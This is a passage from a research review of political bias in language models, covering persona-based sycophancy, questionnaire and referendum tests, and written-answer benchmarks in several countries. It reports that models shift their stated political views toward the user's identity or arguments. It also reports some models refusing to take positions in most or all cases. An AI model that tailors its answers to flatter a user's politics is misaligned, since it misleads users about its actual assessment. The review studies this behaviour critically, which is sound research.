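| Third option | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Fourth option | 0.75 | 0.33 |

The first two answers count as closer to Democrats and the last two as closer to Republicans.

With no asker described, all six models leaned left on all three instruments. On the 500 partisan questions, they were closer to Democrats 70–77% of the time. When the asker was a conservative Republican, that share fell to 14–43%.

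Five of the six models also crossed the midpoint of the PCT, which the study scored from −2 (left) to +2 (right) with both axes combined. DeepSeek-R1 went from −1.26 to +0.73 and GPT-5 from −1.07 to +0.47, while GPT-4o stayed on the left at −0.50. Rewording and translation seldom moved a model across the midpoint, but one sentence about the asker usually did. The survey result is stronger evidence than the PCT result, because a model that strongly agreed with every PCT statement would also score about +0.5 on this scale.

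### Why the progressive asker changed so little

Answers moved by 0.010 on average when the asker was presented as a progressive Democrat, and by 0.081 when the asker was presented as a conservative Republican. The conservative Republican had the larger effect in all six models, but the ratio of about one to eight is not very meaningful, because the leftward shift was zero when Törnberg and Schimmel averaged four runs instead of one.

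The measure also leaves out some leftward movement, because it includes only movement towards Democrats. In the example above, going from the second option to the first is a step to the left, but the distance from Democrats stays at 0.25. The share of questions on which the models were closer to Democrats rose by 10–17 percentage points with a progressive asker, to 85–93%, and fell by 28–62 points with a conservative one. By this share, the ratio of the fall to the rise is closer to three than to eight.

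A ceiling effect could explain much of the remaining difference, because a model that already gives the Democratic answer to three questions in four has much less room to move left than right.

Törnberg and Schimmel argue that the default score is itself partly sycophancy. Their evidence is that models that leaned further left by default tended to move further right for the conservative asker, with a correlation of +0.80. In their view, a model with a fixed ideology should have moved less.

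Six models are too few for a strong conclusion. The usual 95% interval for a correlation of 0.80 with six data points runs from about −0.03 to 0.98. The shift is measured from the default score, so that score enters both sides of the comparison, which alone produces some positive correlation. Even a solid correlation would leave the main question open. If adjusting to the asker brings all models to roughly the same score, those that start further left will shift more, regardless of why they started there.

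The difference is between accommodating a user and having no default. As a rough model, let

score = d + b × v,

where d is the model's own lean, v is the politics of the asker it infers and b is how strongly it accommodates. The experiment shows that b is large. It doesn't show that d is zero. A left-leaning score with no asker described could come from d, or from a guess that the asker is on the left.

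Törnberg and Schimmel took the 30 most partisan questions and asked the models which answer the asker wanted to hear. When the prompt didn't describe the asker, the models named the Democratic answer 75% of the time, compared with 87% for the progressive asker and 19% for the conservative one. This is the paper's best evidence that the default prompt isn't neutral. However, each model gave its own answer in the same reply, so its guess about the asker may have been based on the answer it was about to give.

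Two of their other checks suggest that the left lean doesn't come mainly from the models tailoring their answers to an imagined academic. When asked to describe the likely asker, the models nearly always described a researcher, pollster or academic, but placed that person's politics at 3.9 on a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), almost exactly the middle. The researchers also tried askers with no stated politics. On the 30 questions, describing the asker as a conservative Republican moved answers 0.47 further from Democrats, while the shift was 0.03 for a retiree, 0.04 for an "ordinary American" and almost zero for a student. If the lean came mainly from tailoring answers to an academic, replacing the academic with a retiree should have removed much of it.

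So the default lean probably isn't just sycophancy, and Törnberg and Schimmel accept that it is real under the usual prompts. They also acknowledge that no prompt is clearly neutral, that other descriptions might change the size of the shifts, and that the study covers only American politics and six models from one month.

It is also unclear whether "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" describes the asker or tells the model to play a part. The researchers concede that some of the effect is probably the model following an instruction. Their versions with a researcher from the conservative Heritage Foundation or the progressive Center for American Progress are harder to misread as a request to play a part, and these showed the same asymmetry, though it was smaller.

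### Labels and opinions in other studies

Other teams have found the same kind of movement with different questions. In *Framing the Narrative*, models answered election-survey questions about the United States, Britain and Australia after reading a short biography of the user. Every model with enough usable answers shifted its answers towards the user's stated ideology. On a five-point scale, the gap between answers to liberal and conservative users ranged from 0.61 for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 1.48 for Qwen 3.6 27B. The user's race, gender, age and education made little difference.

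The asymmetry is less consistent. That study also tried politically loaded wordings and premises, and the liberal ones moved answers 0.74 points from the baseline, compared with 0.23 for the conservative ones. These wordings and premises change the question, not the asker, but the result still counts against the idea that models will only move right.

Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested the effects of a user's political identity and stated opinion separately. They asked 13 models to comment on short, balanced news items, with a profile of the user's political group, an opinion from the user, both or neither. Other models scored the comments from −10 (left) to +10 (right). The profile alone shifted all 13 models' comments towards the user's group. The gap in scores between right-wing and left-wing profiles was 4.0 points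 for Mistral Small 3.2 and 15.8 for Kimi K2.5.

The models that responded most to a user's profile tended to respond least to a user's opinion, with a rank correlation of −0.76. Kimi K2.5 moved away from the opinions that users expressed. A study that uses only statements like "I am a conservative" could therefore mismeasure how models treat someone who argues for lower taxes without stating a political label.

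### Longer conversations

Most people don't state their party before asking a question. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025), 38 American students used a chatbot for two weeks, making about 90 queries each. Two models then explained policies on ten political topics with and without the student's chat history, and the students rated how well each explanation matched their own views.

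A student's history alone made no significant difference to the match. When a model could work out the student's politics from the history, the match was about a quarter to half a point closer on a four-point scale than when it couldn't. GPT-4.1 Mini worked out the politics of 71% of the students fairly accurately, and Claude Sonnet 4 did so for 45%. Experiments that tell the model the user's politics directly probably overstate the effect on people who mostly ask about coursework and recipes.

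Timoneda came closer to a normal political conversation, with 7,500 scripted chats in which the user gradually revealed a view, asked a direct question and then pressed twice for an answer. One question was whether abortion should be legal, scored from 0 (never) to 10 (always). Replies that took no position, including those that only described both sides, counted as refusals. These are the results for four of the six systems, with averages for the groups of users who received the lowest and highest scores:

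| System | Refusals | Lowest average | Highest average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 4.82 | 8.40 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 0.09 | 8.21 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 6.65 | 8.35 |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 0.07 | 4.05 |

Gemma 4 refused every time. Claude Opus 4.8 took a position in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users but only 3% of its answers to everyone else. Because of these refusals, most of the averages are based on a minority of conversations.

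GPT-5.5 rarely refused, so its results are the most informative about accommodation. It scored 6.79 when the user had revealed nothing, and averaged about 1.6 points higher for strongly liberal users and 2.0 points lower for strongly conservative ones. It had room to move in both directions and moved almost equally far in each, as the ceiling explanation predicts, but this is only one model on one issue.

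How far the systems accommodated the user also depended heavily on the topic. All six followed the user's opinion of pineapple on pizza, but none softened its condemnation of Nazism for a user who sympathised with it. On climate change, Grok took a position with every user but moved well away from the scientific consensus with sceptics.

Users sway a model more by arguing their side than by asking for its opinion. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 assistants on 38 topics in five-turn conversations with simulated users, in Brazilian Portuguese. The median assistant sided with whichever user it was talking to on 50% of topics when users stated a view and asked for the assistant's, and on 79% when they argued their side without asking.

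In *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues, 2026), simulated users debated the PCT statements with four open models. Each user defended an assigned position with arguments typical of their politics. By the fifth turn, the models accepted the argument 68% of the time when it supported the progressive position and 27% when it supported the conservative one. Sycophancy alone doesn't explain this gap, because it would make the models equally receptive to left-wing and right-wing users.

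Even for the same conservative position, the four models accepted 37% of arguments from left-wing users and 11% of those from radical right-wing users. This second gap is harder to interpret, because left-wing users argue for a conservative policy differently, and perhaps more persuasively. But a model that only agreed with whoever was speaking would not favour progressive positions so strongly. In these four models at least, some of the default lean persists in conversation.

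### Reporting scores by asker

Averaging over neutral paraphrases is reasonable because few users care which one they type, but averaging over askers mixes answers that different people receive. DeepSeek-R1's PCT scores of −1.26 and +0.73 average about −0.27, which looks nearly centrist but matches neither its score with the conservative asker nor its default score. Reporting a wide interval around the average doesn't help much, because random variation between prompts could produce the same interval.

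An average can also obscure a change between versions. Timoneda ran the abortion script on Grok 3 in February 2026 and on Grok 4.3 in July. With refusals counted as 5, the average fell only slightly, from 5.10 to 4.72. But when strongly liberal users were given a position, its average fell from 9.2 with Grok 3 to about 4 with Grok 4.3.

One alternative is to report the default score together with a measure of how far the model follows the user. *Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) does this for factual claims. The paper estimates how confident the user's message and the model's reply each sound, converts both to log odds and fits a line. A slope of 0.2, reported as a score of 20, means the reply moves a fifth as far as the user's apparent belief. In conversation, Claude Fable 5 scored about zero and GLM-5.2 scored 28. Claude Fable 5 scored 19 when users gave it a task that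 assumed the claim was true, so this score also depends on the kind of request.

A single slope can't show that a model moves farther in one direction than the other, as the six models in Törnberg and Schimmel's experiment did, and it leaves out refusals. A short profile would avoid both problems by giving separate scores for an undescribed asker, a progressive, a conservative and one or two people with no stated politics, each with its own interval and refusal rate. It should also specify whether the model was given the user's politics through a label, an opinion or a longer conversation, since models respond differently to each.

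## Other questionnaires and real votes

Debevc and colleagues used the same 62 PCT statements in all 300 prompt configurations. They list this as a limitation because the PCT was written mainly for Western politics and covers few current issues. Researchers have to change the statements to find out whether the lean comes from the models or from the PCT. On other questionnaires, models mostly still lean left, as they did on all three instruments that Törnberg and Schimmel used. Votes on actual legislation give more mixed results.

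### Questions from an academic survey

*Only a Little to the Left* compares the PCT with political items from the World Values Survey, which social scientists have used for decades. Faulborn and colleagues object that the PCT's makers have published little about how they developed its statements, and that some statements steer the respondent. The two instruments gave them 89 statements, and two of the researchers labelled each one as left or right and as economic or cultural.

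GPT-4 then wrote a paraphrase and a political opposite of every statement. For example, the opposite of a statement praising a strong leader who can ignore parliament is one praising a democratic leader who works with it. Combining the original, the paraphrase and the opposite with ten lead-ins gave 30 versions of each statement. Eleven models answered each version three times, nearly always in free text, which produced 88,110 answers. A classifier sorted the answers into agreement, disagreement, neutral and unrelated, and the team dropped about a third of them because the classifier was less than 90% confident.

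The measure starts with the statements on one side, d, which is either left or right:

B_d = (agree − disagree) / (agree + disagree + neutral)

Bias = (B_right − B_left) / 2

The score runs from −1 (left) to +1 (right). For the political opposites, the researchers swap "agree" and "disagree" before counting. If a model changes sides when the wording changes, its answers cancel and the score moves towards zero. A habit of agreeing with everything also cancels, because it raises B_right and B_left equally. The PCT's social axis does not cancel out this habit.

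Building prompt sensitivity into the score this way mixes the size of a lean with its consistency. A model that takes the left side on 65% of the statements and the right side on the rest, whatever the prompt, would score −0.3. A model that takes the left side of every statement, but only in 65% of the prompts, would get the same score.

No model was clearly on the right. The chat models leaned left, and the furthest left were near the middle of the left-hand quadrant, at roughly −0.5 on each axis. If a model gave no neutral answers, a score of −0.5 means it chose the left side three times as often as the right. GPT-4 was close to zero, and GPT-3.5 was well to the left.

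The four base models had overall scores near zero, and each was to the right of its chat-trained version. But their scores switched easily between left and right when the lead-in changed. Llama 2 7B would count as moderately left with a lead-in asking for its "opinion" and strongly right with one asking it to "please respond", whereas no lead-in moved a chat model to the right side of the scale.

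A score near zero is weak evidence of neutrality here, as it was for Rozado's base models, and the classifier rejected so many answers that the intervals were wide. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026) cites a study that found the survey method doesn't work on base models at all. So chat training may move a model to the left or make an existing lean measurable, and this comparison can't fully separate the two.

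The comparison between questionnaires is cleaner because both sets of statements went through the same prompts, classifier and formula, so any difference in scores comes from the statements. The scores differed clearly for four of the 11 models. The PCT exaggerated the overall lean of GPT-3.5 and the cultural lean of Llama 2 13B and both versions of Mistral, while GPT-4 and the larger Falcon scored about the same on both questionnaires.

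The researchers' example of why this happens is less convincing. GPT-3.5 agreed with the PCT statement that people who refuse work shouldn't expect society's support, and with the World Values Survey statement that government should do more to provide for everyone, but many people believe both. The example also runs opposite to the pattern it is meant to explain, because the PCT answer was the more right-wing of the two.

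The two instruments ordered the models similarly, with a Kendall correlation of 0.6 on the cultural axis and 0.71 on the economic one. Of the 55 possible pairs among the 11 models, about 11 were in opposite order on the cultural axis and about 8 on the economic one. Some of the agreement probably comes from the gap between base and chat models, which either instrument would detect.

### The German Wahl-O-Mat

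Voting advice applications are more up to date, and they compare a model with real parties instead of a zero point. For the 2025 federal election, Dormuth, Franke and colleagues (2025), in *A Cautionary Tale About "Neutrally" Informative AI Tools*, gave the Wahl-O-Mat's 38 statements to GPT-4o and two DeepSeek models, five times each. Two of the models answered only after extra prompting, such as an instruction to take the role of a voter. Kurtulus and Kruspe (2025), in *Political Bias in Large Language Models*, asked ChatGPT, Grok and DeepSeek for a position on each statement 100 times in German and 100 times in English. These are some of the agreement scores, in percent:

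| Party | Dormuth and colleagues, average of three models | Kurtulus and Kruspe, ChatGPT in German | Kurtulus and Kruspe, ChatGPT in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left Party | 76 | 66 | 58 |
| Greens | 79 | 84 | 58 |
| Social Democrats (SPD) | 77 | 76 | 55 |
| Free Democrats (FDP) | 45 | 45 | 34 |
| Christian Democrats (CDU/CSU) | 47 | 45 | 26 |
| Alternative for Germany (AfD) | 28 | 26 | 11 |

In English, ChatGPT agreed less with every party, so the drop isn't a move to the right. Kurtulus and Kruspe count only exact matches, so a neutral answer or a refusal lowers a model's agreement with most parties at once.

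In *Large Means Left*, Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025) used the same statements and found that all the open models they tested were left of centre, with the largest furthest left. Changing the language moved a model's score by an average of 3.5 points on a scale from −100 to +100. Their scale follows the seating order in parliament, which places the Greens at zero, so a model that agreed only with the Greens would look centrist.

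The three studies share 38 statements, so they amount to one test repeated on different models. The repetition is still useful, and Hartmann and colleagues got a similar order of parties from an earlier edition.

### The Swiss questionnaire and the Swiss ballot

Barmettler objects that such questionnaires are all abstract, and that a model might answer differently when asked whether to pass a particular law. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) makes a similar objection. Switzerland is a good place to test this because its citizens vote on federal proposals several times a year, and the parties publish voting recommendations.

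Barmettler gave 72 models the 75 questions of Smartvote, a Swiss voting advice application, and kept the 66 that answered enough of them. He compared their answers with those of 184 members of the National Council. He then asked nine flagship models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20, to vote yes or no on 48 federal referendums held between March 2021 and March 2026. The prompts used the official voters' booklets in German, French, Italian and Romansh, at three levels of detail. In the main condition, which used a short summary in German, Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98% of the time, which left eight models.

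For each model, he calculated the rank correlation between the six main parties' positions from left to right and the model's agreement with them. A correlation of −1 means that agreement falls with every step to the right. The average was −0.77 on Smartvote and +0.34 on the referendums, and the correlation was higher on the referendums for all eight models. The models agreed with the Social Democrats 4 points more than with The Centre on Smartvote, but 22 points less on the referendums.

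Five of the eight models agreed most with The Centre, so the +0.34 doesn't mean that the models voted with the right. Even a model that agreed least with the right-wing Swiss People's Party would get +0.09 if it agreed most with The Centre, then with the Liberals, the Green Liberals, the Greens and the Social Democrats.

The models also looked fairly centrist on Smartvote by another measure. When Barmettler placed them on a map built from the politicians' answers, they were left of parliament's average but nearest to the Green Liberals and The Centre. In the agreement scores, 37 of the 66 models did not follow the left-to-right pattern, most often because they agreed most with the Green Liberals. The models did shift between the questionnaire and the ballot, but by less than a reader might infer from −0.77 and +0.34.

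### How far to trust the Swiss result

Smartvote offers four answers, worth 0, 25, 75 and 100 points, while a referendum offers two. Barmettler argues that the change of scale can't have reversed the pattern, but concedes that he can't fully separate its effect from a real change in behaviour. His concession is safer than his argument, because the scale can change which party ranks first.

Suppose a model gives only firm answers, and takes the same side as a left-wing party on 70% of questions and as a centrist party on 60%. If the left-wing party also answers firmly and the centrist one always says "rather yes" or "rather no", Barmettler's formula gives 70% agreement with the left-wing party and 74% with the centrist one. If the only options are yes and no, agreement is 70% with the left-wing party and 60% with the centrist one. The four-point scale favours the centrist party in this example,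 so changing to two answers would work against the shift that Barmettler found, and the change of scale probably didn't cause that shift.

Memorization is a more serious problem, because the models' training data may include the referendum results. GPT-5.4 voted with the winning side 97.9% of the time, and Barmettler calls memorization the main threat to that figure. Memorization could also explain the shift towards centrist parties. A model that repeated the outcomes would agree most with whichever party won most often, and in a country governed by consensus that is probably a centrist one. Barmettler wrongly rules this out, arguing that knowing the outcome doesn't determine which party a vote matches.

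He also compared referendums held before and after each model's release and found no significant difference in how often the models matched the outcome. Llama's match rate fell from 75% to 62.5% and Command A's from 80% to 75%. This is some evidence against memorization, but only eight votes came after each model's release, so a single vote changes the later match rate by 12.5 points.

Barmettler acknowledges that all the votes also come from one wording at a temperature of zero. The models did vote the same way across the three levels of detail 81–96% of the time, although Grok's share of yes votes rose from 6% to 25% with the full text.

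Eight models are enough to show a shift that all of them share, but little more. Barmettler reports that a model's Smartvote position doesn't predict how it votes, with a correlation of −0.25. The rough 95% interval runs from −0.8 to +0.55, so the true relationship could be strong in either direction. The models' Smartvote positions were also close together, which leaves little variation from which to predict votes.

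It's also unclear that the difference is between abstract and concrete questions, though the two sets of questions certainly differed. One Smartvote question proposes a national minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month, which is hardly abstract. The prompts differed too, since the Smartvote prompts included arguments for and against and the main referendum prompt did not.

Barmettler's preferred explanation is that the models are cautious. Left-wing parties more often recommend change, so a model that rejects most proposals agrees with them less often without becoming more right-wing. This explanation fits Grok and Mistral, the two models that voted no on nearly everything. It doesn't easily fit the other six, whose share of yes votes in German did not differ significantly from half.

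Language adds to the uncertainty. "Consistency" here is the share of referendums on which a model gave the same answer in every language, leaving out refusals:

| Model | Consistency | Yes, German | Yes, French | Yes, Italian | Yes, Romansh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98% | 48% | 48% | 46% | 46% |
| Claude | 94% | 50% | 46% | 50% | 48% |
| Qwen | 83% | 45% | 52% | 51% | 46% |
| Grok | 83% | 6% | 17% | 10% | 13% |
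| DeepSeek | 81% | 54% | 60% | 56% | 58% |
| Command A | 77% | 50% | 50% | 40% | 54% |
| Llama | 58% | 65% | 54% | 94% | 58% |
| Mistral | 50% | 17% | 19% | 38% | 82% |

Grok's 83% consistency is less impressive than Qwen's, because a model that voted no as often as Grok but otherwise at random would be consistent about 61% of the time. Mistral refused 42% of the Romansh questions, so its 82% rests on about 28 votes. The comparison with the parties uses only the German votes. Llama approved 94% of proposals in Italian, so it could easily agree with different parties in that language.

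### Parliamentary motions in three countries

Chen and colleagues collected far more votes for *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, covering 2,701 Dutch, 10,584 Norwegian and 2,480 Spanish motions. The models received only the part of each motion that proposes an action and voted for or against it, with the option to abstain on Spanish motions. Most of the models were small or older, such as GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini and open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

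To turn votes into positions, the researchers used the Chapel Hill Expert Survey, in which political scientists rate parties on an economic left–right scale and on a second scale from green and libertarian to traditional and authoritarian. They fitted a formula of this kind to the parties alone:

position = b₀ + Σ_j b_j · v_j,

where v_j is +1 for a vote in favour of motion j and −1 for a vote against, and b_j is the weight of that motion. The weights come from partial least squares, a regression method that looks for the patterns of votes that best track the experts' ratings. When the researchers left out one party at a time, the votes still recovered 81–97% of the variation in the ratings. They then put each model's votes into the same formula.

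Chen and colleagues describe the results as centre-left in all three countries. In Norway the models were close to the main progressive parties, and in Spain they fell between the moderate left and the centre. The Dutch result is harder to call centre-left. The models scored about 4 to 6 on the economic scale, which runs from 0 to 10, and 5 to 6 on the social one, where the progressive parties score 1 to 2. A model that votes erratically would also tend to score around the middle.

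As on Smartvote, the models look more left-wing when judged by their percentages of agreement than by their positions. In all three parliaments, they agreed most with left-wing parties and least with the far right. But agreement depends on how often the models and the parties vote yes. If a left-wing party supports 80% of motions and a right-wing party 40%, a model that approves every motion will agree with them 80% and 40% of the time, whatever the motions propose.

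A second experiment avoids this problem by comparing each model with itself. The researchers told the models that a particular party had proposed the motion, and measured how support changed:

entity bias = % support with the party named − % support with no party named.

Most models became less willing to support a motion when it was attributed to a conservative or far-right party. The effect was especially strong in GPT-4o mini in all three countries. But Llama 2 often became more supportive whichever party was named, and DeepSeek turned against motions attributed to almost every Spanish party. This test shows a reaction to party names, not a preference for left-wing policies.

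The paraphrase tests covered only the Dutch and Norwegian motions. They added detail to the instruction, replaced "for" and "against" with three other pairs of labels such as "support" and "oppose", and reversed the order of the labels, but didn't reword the motions. The smaller models' votes sometimes flipped and the two GPT models' votes rarely did, but the overall positions held.

Barmettler predicts that models will shift to the right on any instrument that presents concrete trade-offs. The Norwegian result seems to be only weak evidence against this, because a motion without its background and arguments doesn't present much of a trade-off. The two studies also used almost entirely different models, so neither refutes the other.

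### Advising other people how to vote

Researchers can also ask models to recommend parties to voters, which is closer to what voters ask of chatbots. The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers: Chatbots are biased and should not be used for political advice* (2026) describes a Danish test of both the models' own positions and their recommendations. On a questionnaire for election candidates, all the models' answers placed them at the centre or to its left. When advising fictitious voters, the models disproportionately recommended three parties: the left-wing Red–Green Alliance, the centrist Moderates and the right-wing Liberal Alliance.

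In *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026), Gemini recommended a party to each of 6,022 people from a German election survey, based on their policy preferences. It recommended the AfD to 29% of them, compared with 20% for a method that used experts' ratings of the parties, and very rarely recommended the Left Party. One possible reason is that Gemini treats the Christian Democrats as more moderate on immigration than the experts do, and so recommends the AfD to voters who want less immigration. Errors about the parties' positions could therefore favour the right even if the model's own questionnaire answers leaned left.

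Grok's results differed widely between two tasks. When Kurtulus and Kruspe tested Grok 3 mini on the Wahl-O-Mat in English, it agreed most with the Greens and the Social Democrats. Fratzscher (2026), in *Die meisten KI geben fundierte und ausgewogene Politikempfehlungen*, asked five chatbots to play an economist and judge four possible German governments on 37 indicators. SuperGrok 4.1 rated an AfD government the most effective on 24 of them. Of the other four chatbots, only DeepSeek ever rated it the most effective, and only at reducing immigration. The two studies used different versions of Grok, so the change of task may not fully explain the difference.

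### What a pooled score would hide

If a model leans the same way on questionnaires with different questions and scoring, the lean is unlikely to come from the quirks of any one of them. This evidence is weaker when the questionnaires are similar. The PCT and 8 Values, for example, both ask for agreement or disagreement, so a habit of disagreeing could distort both results, and a high correlation between them wouldn't reveal it. The World Values Survey result is stronger support for a left lean in chat models, because the survey's scoring cancels the effect of that habit and most of the answers were free text.

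Averaging a model's scores is misleading when the instruments disagree. Suppose a model scores −0.4 on a questionnaire and 0 on a set of votes, both on a scale from −1 to +1 and each with a standard error of 0.05. Averaging them as two measurements of the same thing gives −0.2, with a 95% interval from −0.27 to −0.13, which excludes both scores.

The alternative is to treat the two instruments as a sample of all the instruments a researcher might have used. The standard error then comes from the gap between the two scores and rises to 0.2. With only two instruments, the 95% interval is −0.2 plus or minus 2.5, which is wider than the scale. Another 300 prompts on the same questionnaire wouldn't narrow it. Until researchers have run many more instruments on the same models, reporting a separate score for each instrument is more informative.

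## Written answers and how readers judge them

People who use a chatbot for politics usually ask for an essay, a speech or a summary of the arguments, and rarely ask it to rate a list of statements. The text they get can lean one way without stating a position. When Röttger and colleagues let two models write freely about the PCT statements, many answers switched from agreement to disagreement, so multiple-choice scores may not predict the leanings of the text these users read.

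To measure the political lean of a model's ordinary written answers, a researcher collects requests that resemble real ones, has the model write a text for each, and has a person or another model label each text's stance. Each step adds error that a larger sample doesn't necessarily remove.

### Building realistic requests

For *IssueBench*, Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2026) started with 1.77 million opening messages that people had sent to chatbots. They removed messages that were not in English or were obviously unrelated to politics, such as those about programming, then used GPT-4 to pick out about 32,100 that touched on politics. They used software to group similar messages and drew 212 issues, such as marijuana legalization, from the groups.

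About 8,700 of the political messages asked for help with writing. Four graduate students replaced the topic of each with a blank and kept the spelling mistakes, which produced 3,916 different templates. Combining these with a neutral, a positive ("being a good idea") and a negative version of each issue gives 2,490,576 prompts. The experiments tested ten models, including GPT-4o-mini, Grok-3-mini and DeepSeek-v3, on 1,000 of the templates, or 636,000 prompts. The requests are realistic but not representative, since they come from people who tried chatbots on a few research sites or shared their conversations.

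Another model, Llama 3.1 70B, then labelled each text as only supportive, mostly supportive, neutral or ambivalent, mostly critical, only critical, or a refusal. To check Llama's labels, two of the researchers labelled 500 texts by hand, and they disagreed with each other on only 14. Llama was less reliable, with an F1 score of 0.77. This score combines the share of a category's texts that the classifier finds with the share of its labels that are right, and 1 is perfect. The score rose to 0.88 when "only" and "mostly" counted as the same label, and Llama almost never mistook support for criticism.

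Errors of this kind don't average out. If t is the true share of supportive texts, h the share of those that the classifier recognizes and f the share of other texts that it wrongly labels as supportive, then

measured share = h·t + f·(1 − t).

If the true share t is 30%, the hit rate h is 90% and the false-positive rate f is 10%, the measured share is 34%. Adding another million texts would still give about 34%. A hand-labelled sample is needed to measure this error.

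### Consistent stances, closer to Democrats

When the prompt was neutral, at least half of each model's texts fell into the same category on more than 70% of the issues. For GPT-4o-mini, this happened on 180 of the 212 issues. Its texts were usually neutral on 69 of those 180 and usually took a side on the other 111.

The 50% rule is lenient because nearly half of the texts can differ from the majority. It is also strict about degrees of support, so a model that wrote 45% "only supportive" texts, 45% "mostly supportive" and 10% neutral would not count as consistent, although it never criticized the proposal. Some of the consistency is desirable, since 25 of the issues are crimes or hateful ideologies.

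To measure partisanship rather than just support or opposition, Röttger and colleagues matched 20 of the issues to iSideWith, a website where volunteers vote on policy questions. For each policy, they subtracted the share of each party's voters who opposed it from the share who supported it, and did the same with the models' texts, giving scores from −1 to +1. On average, the models' scores differed from Democratic voters' by 0.27 and from Republican voters' by 0.77. The models were closer to Democrats on 17 of the 20 issues.

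Twenty issues is hardly more than the PCT's 18 economic statements, and using more templates per issue doesn't increase the number of issues. If the 20 were a random sample of political issues, the 95% interval for the share on which models are closer to Democrats would be about 62% to 97%. That interval excludes an even split, but the issues aren't a random sample, and visitors to iSideWith may not be typical voters.

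### The same method in Sweden

In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) adapted this method for Sweden's parliamentary election of September 2026. They took 97 issues from three Swedish voting advice applications, added ten of their own, and translated 77 of the templates. Combining every issue with every template in neutral, positive and negative versions gave 24,717 prompts per model, or 148,302 across the six models.

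Chalmers University of Technology, which led the study, announced the results under the heading *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026); the sixth was Grok.

The paper gives each model a position on each issue by scoring its texts from +2 (only supportive) to −2 (only critical), leaving out refusals and taking the average. On whether Sweden should introduce a third legal gender, Grok wrote 11 texts that were only supportive, one mostly supportive, 25 neutral, 17 mostly critical and 20 only critical:

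(2·11 + 1·1 + 0·25 − 1·17 − 2·20) / 74 = −0.46.

The parties' positions come from the voting advice applications, which code them as −2, −1, +1 or +2. A model's distance from a party is the average gap between their positions over the 97 issues. All six models were closest to the Social Democrats, at distances of 1.45 to 1.52, but Grok was almost as close to the Moderates, the centre-right party that led the outgoing government. After correction for the number of comparisons, no model was significantly closer to one party than to another.

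A weakness of this measure is that it would place a model that always wrote neutral texts nearest to the party with the mildest positions, whatever those positions were. Such a model would have a position of 0 on every issue, so its distance from a party would be 1 if the party's positions were all mild and 2 if they were all strong. GPT comes close to this case because most of its texts were neutral on 77 of the 107 issues.

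Subtracting GPT's distance from each party removes much of this effect. In the table, which lists the parties roughly from left to right, a minus sign means that the model was closer to the party than GPT was:

| Party | Claude | DeepSeek | Gemini | Mistral | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left Party | −0.06 | −0.06 | −0.05 | −0.07 | +0.14 |
| Green Party | −0.07 | −0.10 | −0.06 | −0.11 | +0.12 |
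| Social Democrats | −0.04 | −0.07 | −0.03 | −0.07 | −0.03 |
| Centre Party | +0.02 | +0.06 | +0.02 | +0.02 | +0.14 |
| Liberals | +0.01 | +0.01 | +0.01 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Moderates | +0.04 | +0.04 | +0.02 | +0.03 | −0.07 |
| Christian Democrats | +0.07 | +0.10 | +0.07 | +0.09 | −0.03 |
| Sweden Democrats | +0.04 | +0.07 | +0.03 | +0.06 | −0.11 |

Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Mistral were slightly closer than GPT to the three parties on the left and slightly further from the three on the right. Grok mostly showed the reverse. These differences are tiny on a scale four points long, and GPT isn't a perfectly neutral baseline, so they are only weak evidence that four of the "middle-ground" models lean slightly left of the fifth, GPT.

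Even that hint may reflect a tendency to write in favour of whatever the prompt mentions, rather than a political leaning. No model wrote mostly critical texts on any issue under the neutral prompts, and one of the paper's examples of a neutral prompt is to write an essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, which is practically a request for support. The five models other than Grok averaged +0.83 on introducing a third legal gender and +0.79 on repealing the Gender Recognition Act, although these proposals point in opposite political directions. If the left-wing parties support more of the 97 proposals, this tendency would bring a model closer to them.

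Grok's difference is harder to explain this way because its answers took the conservative side both times. It wrote against the third legal gender and strongly in favour of the repeal (+1.92).

The labels are also less certain than those in *IssueBench*, because Gemini 2.5 Flash assigned them and human coders had not finished checking a sample of 540 when the paper came out.

The models' default stance mattered little once the prompt asked for a particular side. The models wrote supportive texts 83–93% of the time when the prompt called the proposal a good idea, and critical ones 97–99% of the time when it called the proposal a bad idea. As Chalmers University of Technology points out, the study didn't test what happens when a chatbot can also draw on the user's earlier conversations.

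### Left in the United States, centrist in Sweden

A model can lean left in one country and sit in the centre of another without changing a word, because "left" is a distance from a reference point:

lean = model's position − political centre of the country.

Suppose a model is at −2 on an invented scale from −10 (left) to +10 (right), where the American centre is at +1 and the Swedish centre is at −1.5. The model is three points left of centre in the United States and half a point left of centre in Sweden.

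Americans disagree about the death penalty along party lines, for example, so a text in favour of abolition counts as left-leaning in the United States and would add to a model's left-wing score. Sweden abolished the death penalty long ago, and it isn't among the 107 Swedish issues, so the same text would have no effect on the model's score there.

Sweden has higher taxes and a larger welfare state than the United States. Bruinsma and colleagues suggest that such differences explain why models that lean towards the Democrats don't clearly favour a Swedish party. This is probably part of the explanation, but Germany also has a larger welfare state than the United States, and models still agreed most with left-wing parties on the Wahl-O-Mat.

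The two writing studies also measured closeness differently. The models in *IssueBench* were 14% of the scale's length away from Democratic voters and 39% away from Republican voters. In the Swedish study, even the nearest party was 36–38% away. Some of that gap comes from the coding, because a party's coded position is never zero, while a divided group of voters can average close to zero. Still, the Swedish result is better described as "not close to any party" than as agreement with the Social Democrats.

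The studies also used different models and languages, so they can't isolate the effect of the reference point. A direct test would have the same models write about the same issues and compare the texts with voters' opinions in both countries.

### Asking American readers

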